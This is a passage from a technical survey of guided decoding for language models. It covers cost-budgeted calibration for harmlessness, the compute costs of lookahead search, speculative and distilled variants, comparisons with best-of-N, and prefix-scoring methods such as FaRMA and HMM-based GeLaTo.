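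LARA guarantees that the average cost meets the budget, but in this example one answer in five is still harmful. The result also depends on sampling from π_m. A decoder that always takes the highest score would pick the harmful answer every time for m below 1 and never for m above 1, so no multiplier would give it an average cost of 0.2. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call LARA a heuristic for decoders that choose token by token. They treat best-of-N as the exact case, although it only approximates π_m, and they warn that setting N below the number of responses used in calibration makes the multiplier too aggressive.

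They also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the right one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. At practical sizes, their error bound is too loose to be useful, so confidence in the method has to come from the experiments. For example, if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers multipliers up to 2, the bound on the error in average cost from using 20 responses per prompt exceeds 18,000, although the true error cannot exceed 2.

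### What LARA measured

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the multiplier on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the results to be cautious. They then applied best-of-20 to a Llama model with three billion parameters and varied the cost budget, where a lower cost means less harm.

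| Budget τ | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | the budget is out of reach |

The average cost stays within every budget that the model can meet. The multiplier also shows when a budget is becoming hard to meet, which a hand-set weight does not. When the budget tightens from −4.25 to −4.50, the multiplier grows tenfold but lowers the average cost by only 0.14, because hardly any safer responses are left to choose.

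The budget is harder to interpret. The researchers used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size, because the Qwen model was more harmful initially. Their cost models, like DeAL's reward models, learned from comparisons between answers, so no score has a fixed meaning. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) show in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that one such model gave a cost of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to advice that a character in a novel should call a locksmith. Their own cost model, which learned from answers labelled safe or unsafe, gave the same advice 0.05. A threshold is easier to justify when the scores come from a model trained on such labels.

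Chittepu and colleagues then compared methods on 1,024 prompts, using separate reward and cost models as judges. Among the methods that don't change the model's weights, best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless, but Safe-RLHF, another training method, was better overall. Decoders that used LARA's score token by token gave less helpful answers than the unguided model. Those decoders score unfinished text directly, so LARA still hasn't been tested with lookahead.

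With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, best-of-N results barely changed whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. That is plausible, but another possibility is that the multiplier mainly affects scores from models like the ones that guided the selection. There are no human ratings that could settle the question.

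With DeAL, a developer could set h to r − m · c, decode a set of prompts with several values of m, and keep the smallest m that meets the budget. This takes more computation than LARA's calibration, but it tests the decoder that will be used.

### Limits on every response

A limit on average safety cost can be met even when some responses far exceed it. If 90 responses have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 10, the average is 1, which meets a budget of 1. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) instead gives each response its own budget. Its decoder, InferenceGuard, adds up the safety cost as the text grows and applies a large penalty once the budget is used up, however high the reward. Costs are never negative, so a response that goes over its budget cannot get back under it.

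Under an infinite penalty, the best possible decoder provably stays within budget with probability one if any decoder can. The theorem doesn't cover the beam search used in the experiments, which kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, a model that already had safety training. Competing decoders that used a multiplier often had a reasonable average cost, but too many of their individual responses broke the limit, and they were needlessly cautious with answers that were already safe. One of them stayed safe mainly by writing very short answers.

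Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold d:

r − w · max(c − d, 0).

Unlike a plain weighted sum, this penalty gives no extra credit for being safer than necessary, so a bland refusal gains nothing over a useful answer that is safe enough. They apply the penalty to the average cost during training, but the penalty rule from the A, B and C example still explains their guarantee. The winning policy's penalty can't exceed the reward it gains. If rewards span a range of ρ, the excess cost is at most ρ / w, so a weight of 20 keeps it to at most 0.05 when rewards run from 0 to 1. Their theorem gives the weight as the largest absolute reward divided by the permitted excess. When rewards can be negative, the range can be twice the largest absolute reward, and the weight then has to be twice as large.

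LARA, SITAlign and InferenceGuard all balance learned scores against each other, so they don't address the combination of keywords and harmlessness that DeAL left open. LARA's derivation would allow this combination, because P can be any starting distribution, including the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts. A developer would discard the calibration responses that fail the keyword test, find m from the rest, and discard failing responses again before ranking by r − m · c. A good test would include keyword sets that are likely to lead to harmful sentences, and would count the texts that meet both requirements, because two separate pass rates of 80% are compatible with a joint rate anywhere from 60% to 80%.

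## What lookaheads cost and how to reduce the bill

At every step, a lookahead decoder writes a trial continuation for each of k candidates and then discards nearly all of that text. With a horizon of l tokens, it generates up to k · l trial tokens for each token of output, or up to T · k · l for a text of T tokens. That is as much text as up to k · l complete samples of the same length, whatever the length.

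DeAL's keyword setting, with ten candidates and a horizon of 32, generates 320 trial tokens for each token written. A 20-token sentence can require 6,400 trial tokens, enough for 320 sentences of that length. The setting for ten-word summaries, with five candidates, generates 160 trial tokens per token written. A beam of b prefixes multiplies these figures by b. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder is slow and leave the problem to future work.

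These are upper limits, because a lookahead stops when it reaches the end token. In a 20-token sentence, the lookahead after the first token has at most 19 tokens left to write, the next has 18, and so on. If every lookahead ends where the sentence does, testing one candidate per step takes 190 trial tokens in total, and testing ten takes 1,900, as many as in 95 complete sentences. When lookaheads always run to the end, the search generates about as many tokens as k · T/2 complete samples, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of trial tokens.

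A pass-or-fail test can save many more trial tokens without changing the output. When DeAL's greedy lookaheads run to the end of the text, the next step can always continue the winning lookahead. Once that lookahead has passed the test, no other candidate can outscore it at any later step, so the decoder can output it immediately. If a lookahead wins and passes at the first token, the decoder generates 190 trial tokens for the 20-token sentence instead of 1,900.

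With a graded reward, the shortcut is no longer exact, because a later candidate may score higher. The decoder can still keep the best complete lookahead it has found. Wan and colleagues suggest storing finished trial summaries this way so the decoder can use a good one directly.

### From tokens to elapsed time

Elapsed time grows less than the token count because the decoder can extend all ten lookaheads together in a batch. When a large model generates a token on a graphics processor, much of the time goes into reading the model's weights from memory, and the decoder can use each read for all ten lookaheads. With a horizon of 32, a step takes about 33 rounds of computation, one to rank the candidates and 32 to write the lookaheads.

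On one processor, Wan and colleagues' beam search runs took about 4 hours. With lookahead, decoding XSum took 33 hours, roughly eight times as long. They looked ahead only from the top five tokens. If that means five after each of the beam's ten prefixes, each step of a 24-token summary needs 50 lookaheads averaging about 12 tokens, or 600 trial tokens. Beam search alone generates ten tokens per step, so the token count would have grown about sixtyfold.

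Batching helps most when the processor would otherwise be underused. A busy server already fills its batches with other people's requests, so lookaheads use capacity more nearly in proportion to their full token count, even if each user waits only a little longer.

Caching also saves computation. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and all lookaheads from the same prefix can share them, so the model doesn't have to reread the prompt for each one. The decoder can also reuse greedy lookaheads between steps. After it appends the winning token, it already has the lookahead for the most probable next token, except for that lookahead's last token. DeAL's keyword search would then need 9 × 32 + 1 = 289 new tokens per step instead of 320. However, each branch adds to the cache's memory use.

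Reward-model calls also add to the computation. Scoring ten candidates at each of 20 steps takes 200 calls, and without a cache the reward model rereads the prompt and the text so far on every call. This hardly matters for a reward model with 125 million parameters, but it does for one with eight billion. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found that reward computation took up most of the time in their setting, and they made decoding up to 4.4 times faster by reusing one reward computation for several tokens. That figure doesn't carry over to lookahead decoders because it comes from diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in any order. But a lookahead decoder can do something similar by appending four tokens of the winning lookahead before it searches again. This cuts lookahead computation to about a quarter, but the decoder can then change course only once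 every four tokens.

The main ways to save tokens fit into one formula. Measured in tokens of the large model, the cost of each token written is about

1 + s · k · l · d,

where s is the share of steps at which the decoder looks ahead and d is the cost of a lookahead token relative to one from the large model. Plain lookahead has s = 1 and d = 1. Searching at every fourth token makes s = 0.25, and a draft model reduces d.

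### What the extra computation buys

Nakshatri and colleagues measured how much computation lookahead takes and how much it helps. They looked ahead from each of three candidates, by three tokens for CommonGen sentences and five for harmless replies to users. The formula gives a maximum of 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 model calls per token for CommonGen and 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 for the harmlessness task. They counted 8.6 to 9.0 calls and 14.0 to 15.4 calls respectively, compared with one for greedy decoding.

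The gap comes from lookaheads that end early. In a variant where a draft model generates the lookaheads for OPT-13B, CommonGen required 7.65 lookahead calls for every main-text call. The average lookahead was therefore about 85% of its full length.

DeAL's keyword setting allows about 36 times as many trial tokens as this one, so a developer shouldn't use the range of 8.6 to 15.4 to budget for it.

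The next table gives the percentage of CommonGen sentences that contain every keyword, on 1,000 keyword sets, and the percentage of harmless replies, on 2,000 conversations. The last two columns are calculated from the others and the call counts. "Cost per extra success" is the additional computation, measured in greedy texts, for each text that lookahead turned from a failure into a success.

| Requirement | Model | Greedy | Lookahead | Failures removed | Cost per extra success |
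|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keywords | OPT-13B | 60.8 | 93.1 | 82% | 24 |
| All keywords | Bloomz-7.1B | 88.3 | 96.4 | 69% | 98 |
| All keywords | Qwen1.5-7B | 85.7 | 96.2 | 73% | 76 |
| Harmless reply | OPT-13B | 80.3 | 91.8 | 58% | 120 |
| Harmless reply | Bloomz-7.1B | 72.1 | 87.6 | 56% | 84 |
| Harmless reply | Qwen1.5-7B | 91.8 | 97.2 | 65% | 266 |

Lookahead gains fewer percentage points where greedy decoding already does well, because there are fewer failures to remove. On keywords, it gained 10.5 points for Qwen and 32.3 for OPT, though it still removed about three quarters of Qwen's failures. The decoder runs lookahead on every text, including the many that would have been fine without it, so each extra success takes more compute as the model improves. If a newer model failed 1% of the time and lookahead removed 70% of those failures, each extra success would take more compute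 than generating a thousand texts greedily.

The keyword results also suggest that a large search is not always necessary. DeAL removed 30% to 48% of its models' keyword failures with up to 320 trial tokens per generated token, while Nakshatri and colleagues removed 69% to 82% with nine. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason for the gap is that Nakshatri and colleagues reward the fraction of keywords present, while DeAL's reward is all or nothing. A developer should try a graded reward before lengthening the horizon.

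Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, evaluated the harmlessness of the replies. On 200 of them, its F1 score against human labels was 94%. However, all three crowd workers agreed on only 46% of the replies, and one of the researchers relabelled 134 disputed cases.

### A small model writes and the large model checks

Nakshatri and colleagues reduce decoding time in two ways. The simpler is to have a draft model write every lookahead while the large target model still chooses the candidates. A draft with 125 million parameters takes 7.7% as much time per token as OPT-13B, so decoding on CommonGen takes 1 + 7.65 × 0.077, or about 1.6, times as long as greedy decoding. The smallest Qwen draft takes 34% as much time per token as its target, which raises the ratio to 3.6.

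Their main method also reduces the number of calls to the target model. It builds on speculative decoding, which *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes as follows. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the target model reads them all in a single pass, which yields its own next-token distribution at every position. The decoder accepts tokens from left to right and discards everything from the first rejection on. Checking five tokens this way takes far less time than writing them one by one, and the output still follows the target model's distribution exactly. Nothing in the procedure steers the text towards a requirement, so Nakshatri and colleagues add a reward:

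1. The draft model greedily writes l tokens after the prefix.
2. The target model reads them in one pass. The decoder counts the n tokens that come before the first mismatch with the target's own top choice, and sets the acceptance score to n / l.
3. The reward function scores the prefix together with the n accepted tokens.
4. The decoder compares the acceptance score and the reward with two thresholds and follows this table.

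| Acceptance | Reward | Action |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | append the accepted tokens |
| high | low | look ahead from the target's top k tokens, using the draft model, and append the best |
| low | high | let the target write up to b tokens greedily, with a draft lookahead after each, until the reward is high enough; if it never is, look ahead from the top k tokens |
| low | low | the same as for low acceptance and high reward |

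The saving comes from the first row, where one call to the target can yield several tokens and the decoder needs no alternatives. The full search over k candidates runs only as a fallback.

The paper's prose and pseudocode differ on what the decoder does when the acceptance score is high but the reward is low. In the prose, it discards the draft's tokens, but in the pseudocode it keeps the accepted ones and adds the new token after them. The prose version is safer for harmlessness, because the decoder in the pseudocode keeps tokens that may have lowered the reward.

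The following table uses the smallest draft model in each family. Each entry gives the percentage of texts that meet the requirement, followed by the amount of computation relative to greedy decoding.

| Requirement | Target model | Greedy | Speculative lookahead | Draft writes all lookaheads | Full lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keywords | OPT-13B | 60.8 (1) | 79.8 (1.6) | 81.7 (1.6) | 93.1 (8.6) |
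| All keywords | Bloomz-7.1B | 88.3 (1) | 92.5 (2.6) | 92.3 (3.6) | 96.4 (8.9) |
| All keywords | Qwen1.5-7B | 85.7 (1) | 93.0 (3.0) | 94.3 (3.6) | 96.2 (9.0) |
| Harmless reply | OPT-13B | 80.3 (1) | 87.9 (1.2) | 89.7 (2.1) | 91.8 (14.7) |
| Harmless reply | Bloomz-7.1B | 72.1 (1) | 82.2 (4.3) | 85.8 (5.0) | 87.6 (14.0) |
| Harmless reply | Qwen1.5-7B | 91.8 (1) | 95.6 (2.9) | 97.3 (6.4) | 97.2 (15.4) |

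Speculative lookahead had its best trade-off with OPT-13B on harmless replies, achieving about two thirds of the improvement from full lookahead while taking only about 20% more time than greedy decoding. It was 12.15 times as fast as full lookahead, the top of the paper's headline range of 2.2 to 12.15. The bottom of that range matches a simpler variant in which the draft model generates all the lookaheads. The speculative method was always at least 2.96 times as fast as full lookahead.

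The largest loss was in OPT-13B's keyword coverage, which fell 13.3 points compared with full lookahead. On its own, the 125-million-parameter draft included every keyword in only 1.5% of sentences, so its lookaheads poorly predict what a model a hundred times larger would write. Bloomz and Qwen lost between 2.5 and 4.3 points of full coverage across all the drafts.

A fixed reward threshold may explain part of the loss. In most of the CommonGen runs, the threshold is 0.3 and b is 1. Suppose the keywords are "car", "drive" and "snow", and the prefix is "I drive my car in winter". The prefix contains two of the three keywords, so its reward is 0.67. The draft model continues with "through the snow", but the target model would continue with "through the city". The decoder accepts "through the". The two models' next words then differ, so the target model supplies "city", and the decoder accepts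 it because the reward is still 0.67. Once the sentence passes the threshold, the reward check can't fail, and the decoder is back to greedy search with one keyword still missing.

Nakshatri and colleagues found that a stricter reward threshold improves coverage but reduces the speed-up. They chose the most accurate of the ten fastest combinations of settings, which favours speed. A developer who cares more about coverage could raise the threshold as the sentence grows, so that drafts near the end have to contain nearly all the keywords.

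The speed-ups are estimated from weighted model calls, not from measured running times, and the estimates assume that the three lookaheads at each step run one after another. With batching, full lookahead on the harmlessness task would need about six rounds per token instead of 15, and the speed-up would fall from 12.15-fold to about fivefold, or somewhat more if the fallback lookaheads also ran in batches. The draft and target models must also share a vocabulary, so both usually have to come from the same model family.

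### Training a model on the search results

When the requirement is the same for every request, the developer can run the slow search in advance and train a model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Wan and colleagues used a summarisation model with lookahead as the teacher to write summaries of the training articles. They then trained a student of the same size, which decodes greedily, on the human-written and teacher summaries with equal weight.

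The table shows the results on XSum. DAE again measures errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Seconds per summary | DAE | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.39 | 65.4 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| Reranking teacher | 0.77 | 56.3 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| Student of the reranking teacher | 0.47 | 58.8 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| Lookahead teacher | 3.00 | 52.5 | 38.7 | 35.9 |
| Student of the lookahead teacher | 0.49 | 58.0 | 37.9 | 36.5 |

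The lookahead student takes about a sixth of its teacher's time and keeps 57% of the reduction in DAE errors. Lookahead reduced these errors much more than reranking did, but its student was only slightly better than the reranking student. Part of the improvement from search seems to be hard to pass on through examples.

Repeating the process worked better. Wan and colleagues reranked the student's outputs, trained a new student on the results, and continued for several rounds. The third student had a DAE score of 50.7, lower than the lookahead teacher's, and still decoded greedily. By the fifth round the DAE score had improved to 45.9, but ROUGE-L had fallen from 36.6 to 33.6. The reranker used BS-Fact, and no human annotators judged the students, so it is unclear how much the later rounds improved faithfulness and how much they only improved scores on automatic metrics.

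Distillation also takes compute upfront. Writing the training summaries with lookahead took 10 hours on eight processors, and training took about five more, for a total of 120 processor-hours. Distillation saves 2.5 seconds per summary, so it recovers that time after roughly 170,000 summaries. The student is also trained for a single requirement, so a developer can't turn down its heuristic weight later or give it new keywords with each request. Those abilities were the main reasons to steer during decoding.

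### Looking ahead only at uncertain points

Lowering s, the share of steps with lookahead, keeps that flexibility. The code decoder from He et al. looked ahead only where entropy was high, at 6.75% of steps. With DeAL's keyword setting, that share would reduce compute from 321 to about 23 times that of greedy decoding.

*DeepLook* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to long mathematical solutions. Its decoder writes in segments and computes a confidence for each, which is high when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. If a segment's confidence is in roughly the lowest tenth of the last eight, the decoder discards the segment and samples 64 alternatives. It extends each by several more segments, ranks them by their average confidence over that lookahead, and continues with the best. It also completes some of the other highly ranked alternatives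 and chooses the answer by a vote over all the finished solutions. The decoder looks ahead like this at most twice per problem.

Yang and colleagues compared DeepLook with DeepConf-low, which samples many solutions and filters them by confidence. They tested four models on four competitions of 30 problems each. DeepLook was at least as accurate in 12 of the 16 model-competition pairs and generated 87.3% fewer tokens on average. The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant, and they claim only equal accuracy with much less computation.

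The baseline uses a very large number of tokens, though. Judging by the token counts for 512 ordinary samples, DeepLook still generates the equivalent of 11 to 31 complete solutions per problem. A vote among 20 ordinary samples would use about as many tokens and be a more informative comparison, but the main results include only a single sample and a vote among 512.

The trigger's contribution is also uncertain. Even if a solution's confidence varied at random, about one segment in eight would meet the condition of being the least confident of eight. When the decoder branched at the trigger but picked an alternative at random, accuracy rose by 4.9 points for one model and 0.1 for another. Looking further ahead did seem to matter. In one test, extending the lookahead from one segment to 16 raised accuracy from 73.3% to 83.3%, which is three more problems out of 30.

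On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions require factual knowledge, one model scored 64.6% with DeepLook and 71.7% with the baseline. Yang and colleagues found that a false statement can lead to a consistent, confident continuation, which the ranking then favours.

An uncertainty trigger has the same weakness when the goal is harmlessness. In the earlier example, the model starts to comply with a malicious request with probability 0.95 and to refuse with probability 0.05. The entropy of that choice is 0.20, below the average of 0.30 that He and colleagues measured at ordinary tokens in code, so a decoder that looked ahead only at uncertain points would skip the most important decision in the answer.

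A better rule for harmlessness is to search more at the start of the answer. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) generates an answer in blocks, samples several versions of each block, and keeps the one with the highest reward. For the same total number of samples, taking more in the first blocks worked best, dividing them evenly came second, and taking more in the last blocks worked worst. The order was the same for harmlessness, positive film reviews and mathematics. A lookahead decoder could do the same by searching at each of the first ten or twenty tokens and then generating the rest greedily.

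### The same budget spent on best-of-N

A search that generates as much text as 320 complete samples should do better than drawing 320 samples and keeping the best. Few papers test this. The table groups the comparisons by whether both methods used the same amount of computation and whether the guided method generated trial continuations.

| Comparison | Same computation? | Trial continuations? | Result |
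|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, with reranked beam search | no | yes | lookahead better on its target requirement |
| Wan and colleagues, with reranked beam search | no | yes | lookahead better by human judgement, not by every metric |
| Nakshatri and colleagues, with beam search | no | yes | lookahead better |
| Snell and colleagues, with best-of-N and beam search | yes | yes | lookahead generally worse |
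| Quamar and colleagues, with best-of-30 | yes, in tokens | no | block search better in 31 of 32 cases |
| Berdoz and colleagues, with best-of-2 | yes | no | guided decoding better by reward score |

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared search methods on reasoning problems. It is the only matched comparison in the table that counts trial continuations against the budget. Beam search was best at low budgets and fell below best-of-N at high ones. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, probably because the trials used computation that the other methods put into more candidates. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) left lookahead out of its experiments because of this result.

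That evidence comes from reasoning tasks, using a model that scores the steps of a solution and can therefore score unfinished work directly. Lookahead can help more when scores for unfinished text are nearly useless, as when a required keyword may still appear, so the result may not hold for the requirements that DeAL and A\*esque address.

Quamar and colleagues show that selecting among partial answers during generation can beat selecting among finished answers with the same token budget. GPT-4.1 compared each method's answers with unguided ones. Averaged over eight models, their block search had a win rate 6.5 percentage points higher than best-of-30 on HH-RLHF and 8.4 points higher on HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions. However, the search makes more reward-model calls because it scores every block, while best-of-30 scores only 30 finished answers. The search also scores blocks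 without generating a continuation, so the result supports early guidance but doesn't show whether lookaheads are worth the extra compute.

The decoder in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses two model passes per token and no trial continuations, so the paper compares it with best-of-2. It scored higher in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but best-of-2 was a weak baseline that ranked below plain greedy decoding in a study with 40 human raters. More convincingly, best-of-N did not match the decoder on two datasets even with 50 samples, although on a third it needed only four.

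Theory doesn't resolve the question either. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an advantage for beam search over methods that select among complete answers when computation is limited and the scorer makes errors. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as single-step beam search and warns that widening either one can reduce quality when the scorer is imperfect.

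Whether a search beats independent samples depends largely on how many unlikely choices a good text requires. If it requires only one, such as starting to refuse when that has a probability of 5%, then 320 samples will almost certainly include it. If it requires five, each with a probability of 0.1, only one sample in 100,000 makes them all on average, and the chance of finding one among 320 samples is 0.3%. A search can make the five choices one at a time if its score rises after each. With an all-or-nothing score, which rises only after all five, the search loses much of its advantage over sampling.

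CommonGen is probably closer to the first case. With ordinary sampling, 37.1% of OPT-13B's outputs contained every keyword. Drawing eight samples takes slightly less compute than full lookahead in Nakshatri and colleagues' setting. If the samples were independent, at least one would contain every keyword 97.5% of the time, compared with 93.1% for lookahead. The real figure would be lower, possibly below lookahead's, because difficult keyword sets tend to fail repeatedly. Nakshatri and colleagues did not run this comparison, which would have needed only a few lines of code.

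Best-of-N can also run all its samples at the same time if memory allows, so 320 samples of a 20-token sentence take 20 rounds of computation. DeAL's search would need about 210 rounds, even with batching and early endings, because each step depends on the one before. The total computation for best-of-N can be reduced too. *AdaBoN* (2025) describes methods that drop weak samples early or give more samples to the prompts that need them. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) rewrites an answer from a random point onwards, which halves the number of new tokens and reuses the cache, but the attempts have to run one after another.

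To compare lookahead with best-of-N for a particular application, a developer can run the lookahead decoder on a few hundred prompts and record the tokens each model generates, the reward-model calls and the elapsed time. N is the decoder's average generation compute per prompt divided by the compute for an average complete sample. Best-of-N should use the same reward that guides the lookahead, and a separate judge should score both sets of outputs. The developer should also try smaller values of N, in case the largest favors outputs that score well only because of errors in the reward, and make the final comparison on new prompts.

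## Predicting the outcome without writing it out

A rollout can take dozens of tokens, and the decoder keeps only one number from it. Other methods estimate that number directly from the prefix. Many of them start from Bayes' rule:

P(token | prefix, requirement) ∝ P(token | prefix) · P(requirement | prefix + token)

The first factor comes from the language model. The second is the chance that a text with this beginning will meet the requirement, averaged over everything the model might write next. The logarithm of their product is the usual score with a heuristic weight of 1. The same calculation put "winter" ahead of "summer" by a factor of twenty-five in the first CommonGen example. The second factor is difficult to estimate without a lot of computation.

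### Trained predictors

*FUDGE* (2021) trains a classifier to predict a finished text's label, such as formal or informal, from its beginning alone. The training data are labelled texts, each cut at a random point. If 30% of the training texts with a certain beginning are formal, the best prediction for that beginning is a 0.3 probability of formal, so the classifier learns the average outcome without writing a continuation. However, each new requirement needs its own labelled texts and training.

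The training texts may also differ from what the language model would write. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) avoids this by having the language model complete many prefixes, scoring the completions with a reward model, and training a "prefix scorer" to predict those scores. The method still needs rollouts, but only to train the scorer.

A decoder can apply the prefix scorer to every candidate token, or sample several blocks of text and keep the one with the highest score. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the block method with best-of-N on 1,024 dialogue prompts. Choosing among four blocks of 16 tokens at a time gave a higher reward on the lowest-scoring objective than choosing among 16 complete responses of 256 tokens. It also generated a quarter as many tokens, though it needed more calls to the scorer.

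Scoring every candidate token with an ordinary reward model is slow because each token needs a separate pass. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaRMA, a reward model that scores all possible next tokens in one pass over the prefix, as a language model does.

Training FaRMA alternates between two steps. One teaches it to score the preferred of two complete answers higher. The other pulls the score V of each prefix towards the score of its best extension:

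V(prefix) = max V(prefix + token), over all tokens

Repeating this up to the end of the text makes V the reward of the best possible completion. The table gives results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of 100 Reddit posts. DPO trains the language model itself on preference pairs.

| Method | Language model calls per summary | Reward model calls per summary | Total minutes | Average reward |
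|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO | – | – | 2 | 2.08 |

In a dialogue test with 50 prompts, a separate reward model gave FaRMA a score of 1.80 and Controlled Decoding 1.24. The difference is well beyond the standard errors of about 0.15. A version with half as many parameters scored 1.41. FaRMA was also almost six times as fast as Controlled Decoding.

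Rashid and colleagues argue that Controlled Decoding uses the wrong target. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding picks the second prefix and gives up the chance of a 6. As with lookaheads, this is a mistake only if the decoder can reliably reach the 6. FaRMA samples its tokens from the adjusted probabilities, so it might end up with −6.

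The proof that FaRMA never ranks the start of a best answer below another prefix assumes unlimited training data. With limited data, taking the maximum over tens of thousands of imperfect scores tends to select one that is too high (the winner's curse), and training then passes the inflated score back to earlier prefixes. Averaging the scores is less prone to this error.

A predictor can be much smaller still. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) presents APPS, a particle sampler that favours solutions with a high overall probability. When it resamples, it multiplies each particle's weight by an estimate of what can still follow. In one version, two short rollouts provide the estimate. In another, a small network predicts the rollout result from the language model's internal representation of the prefix, which the decoder has already computed.

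This network was trained on rollouts from 14,468 reasoning problems. Resampling depends only on the differences between competing prefixes' scores, so training subtracts each group's average score and focuses on ranking the prefixes within the group correctly. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three models with seven billion parameters each.

| Benchmark | No estimate of the future | Rollouts | Small network |
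|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 65.1 |
| HumanEval | 56.5 | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| GPQA | 33.7 | 37.7 | 36.2 |

Over all nine combinations of model and benchmark, each estimate adds about 2.4 points. The network beats the rollouts on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, although its training problems came from general reasoning and mathematics collections. That advantage is only three or four problems per model, and each result comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this guided resampling is a heuristic, because without a further correction the sampler no longer targets exactly the intended distribution. They did not test harmlessness or other preferences.

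### The language model as judge

When there are no labelled data, the language model can provide the estimate itself. Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, put the requirement into words, such as "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". They place this statement after the unfinished text and measure how well the text predicts it:

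R = log P(statement | prefix) / length of the statement

The decoder adds λR to the log-probability of the prefix. This is faster than a rollout of the same length because the model can process the whole statement in one pass.

On CommonGen, the decoder raised partial coverage from 88.7% with greedy search to 93.3% for Falcon-7B, and from 88.7% to 97.6% for Falcon-40B. The decoder also adds the keywords' tokens to the candidates at every step, which reduces candidate starvation and may account for part of the gain. It took 4.8 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.0 for greedy search. In the researchers' reimplementation, NeuroLogic A\*esque had similar coverage but was much slower.

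The method also works with requirements that no simple program can check. For question answering, the statement can be a set of retrieved documents, so the decoder favours answers that make the documents easier to predict. On 30 questions, human raters found 70.0% of the expected claims in the guided answers and 63.7% in the greedy ones.

R's weakness is that it measures how strongly the text so far is associated with the statement, rather than the chance of meeting the requirement later. Tu and colleagues tested this with pairs of texts, only one of which came from a sentence with all the keywords. The models usually gave the right text the higher score when the sentences were complete. Accuracy dropped sharply when the sentences were unfinished and differed only in their last word, which is the kind of comparison a decoder makes at every step. Many models then scored a little over 60%,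 compared with 50% for guessing.

In the toxicity experiments with Falcon-7B, the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 21.5% to 12.5%, but the text also became less varied. A developer can try this method in an afternoon, but should first run the same kind of paired test on unfinished texts for their own requirement.

### Exact calculation in a simpler model

The predictors so far approximate the chance of success under the full language model. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeLaTo, which instead approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model (HMM), a model simple enough that the chance of success under it can be calculated exactly. At each position, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The probabilities for the token it writes and for the state it moves to next depend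 only on its current state.

Suppose there are two hidden states, cold and warm. In the cold state the HMM writes "snow" 20% of the time, and in the warm state it never does. From one position to the next it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Let cₙ and wₙ be the chances that "snow" appears among the next n tokens, starting from cold and from warm. With no tokens left, both are zero. Otherwise,

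cₙ = 0.9 · (0.2 + 0.8 · cₙ₋₁) + 0.1 · wₙ₋₁

wₙ = 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.8 · cₙ₋₁) + 0.9 · wₙ₋₁

The bracket covers the case in which the next state is cold: either "snow" comes at once, or it doesn't and must come later.

| Tokens left | From cold | From warm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.092 |

With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 2.7 × 10¹³ ways to write three more tokens. The calculation covers all of them with a few multiplications, because the two states contain everything about the past that affects an HMM's predictions. The decoder computes the table once and uses it for every prefix.

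Suppose that three tokens remain after the candidate, and that the HMM is 90% likely to be in the cold state after "winter" and 10% likely after "summer". The chance of "snow" is then 0.9 × 0.410 + 0.1 × 0.092 = 0.378 after "winter" and 0.124 after "summer". Multiplying by the language model's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 gives 0.076 and 0.050, so a decoder choosing between these two tokens would pick "winter" 60% of the time.

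### Why the keywords always appear

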